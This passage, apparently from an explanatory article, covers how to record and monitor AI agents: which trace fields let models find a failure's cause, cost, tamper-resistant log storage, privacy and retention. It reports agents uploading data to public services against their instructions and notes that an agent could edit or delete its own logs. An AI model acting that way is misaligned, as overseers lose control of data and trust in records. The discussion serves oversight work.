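| Decision | The reference that a component picked, and its type | 0 |
| Provenance | The registry and the retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0 |
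| Relations | Links between events and their sources | 56.2–100 |
| Tools and state | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and memory operations | 81.2–100 |
| Final check | The expected and actual record | 39.6–99.3 |
| Status | Whether each event succeeded, and any error message | 41.0–100 |

The seventh group is identity, which includes the names and roles of the components. A record with identity, decisions, provenance and the final check gave 86.1–100%, but only 5.6–61.8% without identity. Knowing that a component chose the wrong reference is of limited use if the record doesn't identify which one.

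Without the decisions, the two traces in each pair were identical, so no judge could name the right step more than half the time on average. For the same reason, no judge can find the double refund in the shop's action log. The models scored below this limit because they nearly always blamed the step that looked up the reference.

A record with only tool calls, state changes, the final check and the statuses also scored 0%. So the state of the database can show that something went wrong without helping to find the cause. The shop needs the database state to judge the refund, but to fix the agent, it also needs to know that the $120 came from the order lookup, so the entry at 14:02:44 includes this link.

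The decision group is small because it contains only the choice a component made, not the reasoning that may have led to it. Extra information seemed to make some models less accurate. The weakest, Qwen 3.7 Max, named the correct step in 40.3% of cases with all seven groups and in at least 86.1% with only the four useful ones.

Zhu and Pu also tested whether models abstain when a record is insufficient. They used pairs of traces that looked identical but had different causes, and told the models not to name a cause unless the evidence pointed to just one. With very sparse records, no model named a cause. With fuller but still ambiguous records, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case.

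Asking the models to first rule out the alternatives lowered the rates for the first three to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but didn't change the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol abstain in more of the answerable cases, 34.0% instead of 24.3%. A record that looks complete but lacks the deciding field may thus be more misleading than one that is obviously incomplete. The monitoring system could help by marking missing fields as missing instead of leaving them out.

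These runs are artificial, and nearly all the faults follow the same pattern. In a small test with a different fault, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right step in 23 of 25 failed runs when it had the full trace, but in none when the trace left out the decisions. Even then, it could tell with 96.7% accuracy whether a run had failed.

Evidence from more natural failures also supports keeping full records, but it is much less clear-cut. TraceElephant is a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents. Its developers reported gains of up to 76.5% in finding the cause when a model saw full traces, including the agents' inputs, instead of only their outputs. When Zhu and Pu ran their five models on 218 TraceElephant traces, the models named the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of cases with the full content and in none with the content blacked out. Full records are therefore necessary for this task, but even with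 them the models missed the decisive step in most of these real failures.

### Records written by the agent being judged

An agent's notes can show what it was trying to do, but they aren't reliable evidence of what it did. So the agent writes none of the entries in the record for order 4417, although one of them includes its message to the customer.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler and Biagiola, 2026) uses rules to observe agents at the level of the computer system. It cites two cases that OpenAI disclosed. In one, an agent had already retrieved the right data, but uploaded it to a public website without permission because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. In the other, agents had to work on a spreadsheet using only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service.

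A system-level record can show such an upload even if the agent never mentions it. But a judge also needs the agent's instructions, because they contained the ban on outside services, and the record alone would probably not show why the upload was wrong.

Where the log is stored also matters. Bühler and Biagiola note that an agent on a user's machine typically has the same privileges as the user. If the log is an ordinary file on that machine, the agent can change or delete it, perhaps only because it was asked to free up disk space. It is safer to send each entry straight to a system where the agent can add entries but not edit them.

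Independent software can also record something false. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent applications. One fault overrode a guardrail, a check meant to block forbidden requests. The guardrail then recorded "pass" for a request it should have stopped.

Models could almost never identify this fault from one trace. Across all ten kinds of fault, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model tested, identified the type in only 24.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a second trace to compare, from the same task without the fault. This raised the share of oversized responses, one kind of fault, that models found by up to 55 percentage points. The second trace didn't solve the problem with the guardrail.

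A monitoring system should store the request and the policy along with the guardrail's verdict, so that a later judge can repeat the check instead of trusting the verdict.

### What does it cost to keep all this?

Recording everything can be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports on Splunk's 2026 survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals. In 57% of organisations, monitoring cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and half had received an unexpectedly high bill for monitoring data that year. Splunk has an interest in the topic because it sells monitoring software, and the figures cover all kinds of software, not just agents. But agents produce a lot of text, so they are unlikely to make monitoring cheaper.

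One span in the traces collected by Zhang and colleagues was 13,802 characters long, and a trace had about 100 spans. They shortened the span to a line of 245 characters by keeping the basic data and cutting off most of the content. The shortened line is enough to see how long a step took, but not to check what the agent wrote.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The data is also spread across companies that don't share it. They recommend logging less detail overall and monitoring risky uses more closely. As a precedent, they point to network security, where companies moved to recording a sample of traffic, such as one packet in every 1,000.

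Sampling works well for estimating how often something happens but badly for settling a dispute, because a random sample of one in 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing the record of a particular refund. So the shop should keep a short record of every refund, and can sample the long traces of harmless lookups. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that the short record can still be informative if it includes the agent's choice and the source of each value.

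The monitor's calculations also cost money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations, which once added 23% to the computing cost of running a model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flagged. A shop could do the same by using a program to compare the refunded total with the amount paid, and a language model only for the unclear cases. It would still have to pay to record the state for every refund, because it can't go back and capture that state once the cheap check has flagged one.

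One objection is that companies should limit what agents can do instead of watching them, for instance by blocking second refunds. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but reply that limits prevent only the failures somebody has predicted. The shop's refund tool should reject a second refund, and the record should still show that the agent attempted one.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

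The most useful entries in a trace are often the most private. A customer may explain a cancellation by mentioning an illness or a divorce, and recording a full trace copies this into the monitoring system, where more people may be able to read it. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format to specify from the start what gets logged, who can see it and how long companies keep it.

A shop can reduce the risk by storing the text separately and keeping only a hash, a short code calculated from the text, in the main record. Few people need access to the text, and the shop can delete it sooner than the main record. Until then, anyone with access can recalculate the hash to check that nobody has changed the text. Once the shop deletes the text, a judge can't learn from the hash what the customer asked for. Hashes also hide short values such as phone numbers badly, because someone can calculate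 the hash of every possible number and look for a match.

A monitoring system can also store a value in a less revealing form if the verdict doesn't depend on the omitted detail. For example, to check whether the agent verified a customer's identity, a judge needs to know that the check succeeded and when, but not the customer's date of birth.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Once these rules apply to them, companies that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Kanerika's *AI agent observability* gives the same period. High-risk uses include decisions about credit or hiring, so a shop's cancellation agent probably isn't high-risk.

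A log can meet the legal minimum and still be useless for a particular judgement, sometimes because it wasn't kept long enough. If customers can dispute a payment for a year, a shop that deletes its records after six months will have nothing to check later complaints against. The shop would do better to keep the short record of each refund for as long as someone can dispute it, and to delete the conversation earlier unless a dispute is open.
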